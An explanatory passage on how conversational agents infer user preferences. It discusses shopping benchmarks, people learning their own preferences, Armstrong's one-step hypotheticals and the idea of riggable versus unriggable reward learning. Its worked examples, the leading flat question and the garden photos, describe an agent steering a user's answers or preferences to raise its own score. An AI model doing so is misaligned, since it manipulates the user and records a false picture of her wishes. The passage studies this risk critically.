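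Although CoPref uses the word "construct", the user's target item fixes her preferred value for every feature from the start, and the conversation only makes her aware of these values. Two agents that explained lug depth differently could never leave her wanting different boots. The strict scoring also counts recommending another item as a failure, even if she would have been just as happy with it as with the target. In *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, some users ask for a feature that no suitable product has and settle for another when the agent can't find it. Others have niche preferences that they would be unlikely to think of unprompted.

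An agent can badly misjudge what a user wants if it ignores that she is still learning what she likes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still finding out what gave them reward. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the observer assumed that a learner already knew what gave her reward, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. When it allowed for learning, it usually did much better, even if it was wrong about the details of how she learned.

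A person's choices can even reveal more about her preferences while she is still learning what the options do. Suppose each of two buttons gives an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again shows that she liked the apple. Giles and Chan's results also support letting people practise before the agent relies on their answers. Without practice, the agent could repeat an early question later to see whether the answer has changed.

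### What contradictory answers can still show

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone, at different times and in different words, what she would pay for a small violin. Her answers vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5, but they follow a pattern that depends on whether it is morning, midday or evening, and on whether the question (accurately) calls the violin "handmade".

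The example illustrates his proposal to define a person's values partly by her answers to *one-step hypotheticals*. A hypothetical here is a brief event, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes her think about something and judge one state of affairs better than another. It is "one-step" because it must be the first such event in a short period, perhaps a week, which gives the agent little chance to talk her into anything. The questions can cover matters she has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe. There are too many questions to ask, so the agent would have to estimate most of the answers.

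One reader objected that a question like this might force the person being asked to make up an answer, which she would then stick to to be consistent. Armstrong replied that hypotheticals would reveal some preferences and create others. He expects the answers to contradict one another more than answers to ordinary questions do, but not to be random. How they vary with the wording and the time of day is itself information about her.

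In the violin example, the agent could take the mean of her prices, give the evening prices more weight because there are fewer of them, or work out which time of day represents her best. It could also ask whether she really cares about handmade things or just likes the word "handmade". These choices depend on her preferences *about* her preferences, such as whether she would rather shop with her morning judgement.

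Armstrong thinks that in practice the agent could ask only one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed and made further answers unreliable. It would have to learn the pattern elsewhere. If it knew from her other purchases that she offers 20% more in the evening, an evening price of £6 would suggest about £5 at other times. A commenter on the post wonders whether the later answers are really less reliable, since opinions usually improve with thought. That seems right for lug depth, but less so if her later answers reflect what the agent has said to her.

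### When an agent picks a question for its answer

If the wording of a question can change the answer, an agent may have a reason to choose the wording that suits it. Suppose flat B is no longer available and the agent has only flat A to recommend. As before, A is worth 10 to the user if she values quiet and 4 if she values nearness. The probability that she values quiet is 0.8. The agent records whatever she says as her preference, and its success depends on how well the flat fits that record.

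The agent can ask a neutral question, "Quiet or near work?", or a leading one, "Wouldn't you love somewhere quiet?" The user answers the neutral question correctly. Everyone who values quiet says yes to the leading question, but so do three-quarters of those who value being near work.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent records "quiet" | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Average score by the agent's record | 8.8 | 9.7 |
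| Average value to the user | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The agent gains 0.9 by asking the leading question, and the user gains nothing. The agent has a reason to ask even when it already knows what she will say. Her answer then gives it no new information, but the agent treats the answer as an endorsement.

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, what it will conclude about the reward function by acting differently. For a single question, this means that

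$$\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,\hat p(w\mid r)$$

has to be the same for every question $q$, where $\hat p(w\mid r)$ is the probability that the process gives to utility function $w$ after answer $r$. The process in the example fails, because the average probability of "quiet" is 0.8 with one question and 0.95 with the other.

An agent that uses Bayes' rule passes automatically. The rule makes $P(r\mid q)\,p(w\mid r)$ equal to $P(r\mid q,w)\,p(w)$, and the probabilities of all the answers she might give add up to 1, so the sum is always $p(w)$. In the example, a Bayesian agent treats a yes to the leading question as weak evidence, raising the probability that she values quiet only from 0.8 to 0.84. A no lowers it to 0, and the average is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.8. If B were still available, the leading question would have an EVOI of 0.3, compared with 1.2 for the neutral one, so the agent would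 have a good reason to ask the neutral question.

An unriggable process can still learn the wrong preferences, because the condition only covers averages. Suppose users are equally likely to want quiet or nearness, and one question is so confusing that everybody gives the opposite of their real answer. An agent that took these answers at face value would still record "quiet" half the time, as it should, but it would be wrong about every user. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process *uninfluenceable* if what it learns depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the range of possible environments is rich enough.

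The Bayesian reply assumes that the agent has the right response model. If the agent doesn't know that the question is leading, it can't exploit the wording on purpose, but it can still ask the question and believe the answer.

The reply also assumes that there is a fixed fact about what the user wants, and there may be none if her preferences are constructed. Suppose she has never thought about gardens. If the agent shows her photographs of them, there is a 90% chance that she will want one, and otherwise the chance is 10%. A Bayesian agent can predict this without breaking any rule of probability, because it is predicting a change in her and not in its own evidence. If it aims to satisfy whatever she wants at the end, and gardens are easy to supply, it has a reason to show her the photographs. If it instead aims to satisfy what she wanted at the start, it has to ignore what she has learned,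 including things she may be glad to know.

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals favour her first reaction, while CoPref favours her informed preference. CoPref can treat the informed preference as correct because the target item never changes, so a high score on CoShop doesn't show whether an agent would steer a real person. The agent can't resolve this by asking her which of the two to follow, because her answer may also depend on when and how it asks. It can make steering her harder by choosing its examples before it knows which flats it would like to let, and by showing her the quiet courtyard as well as the garden.
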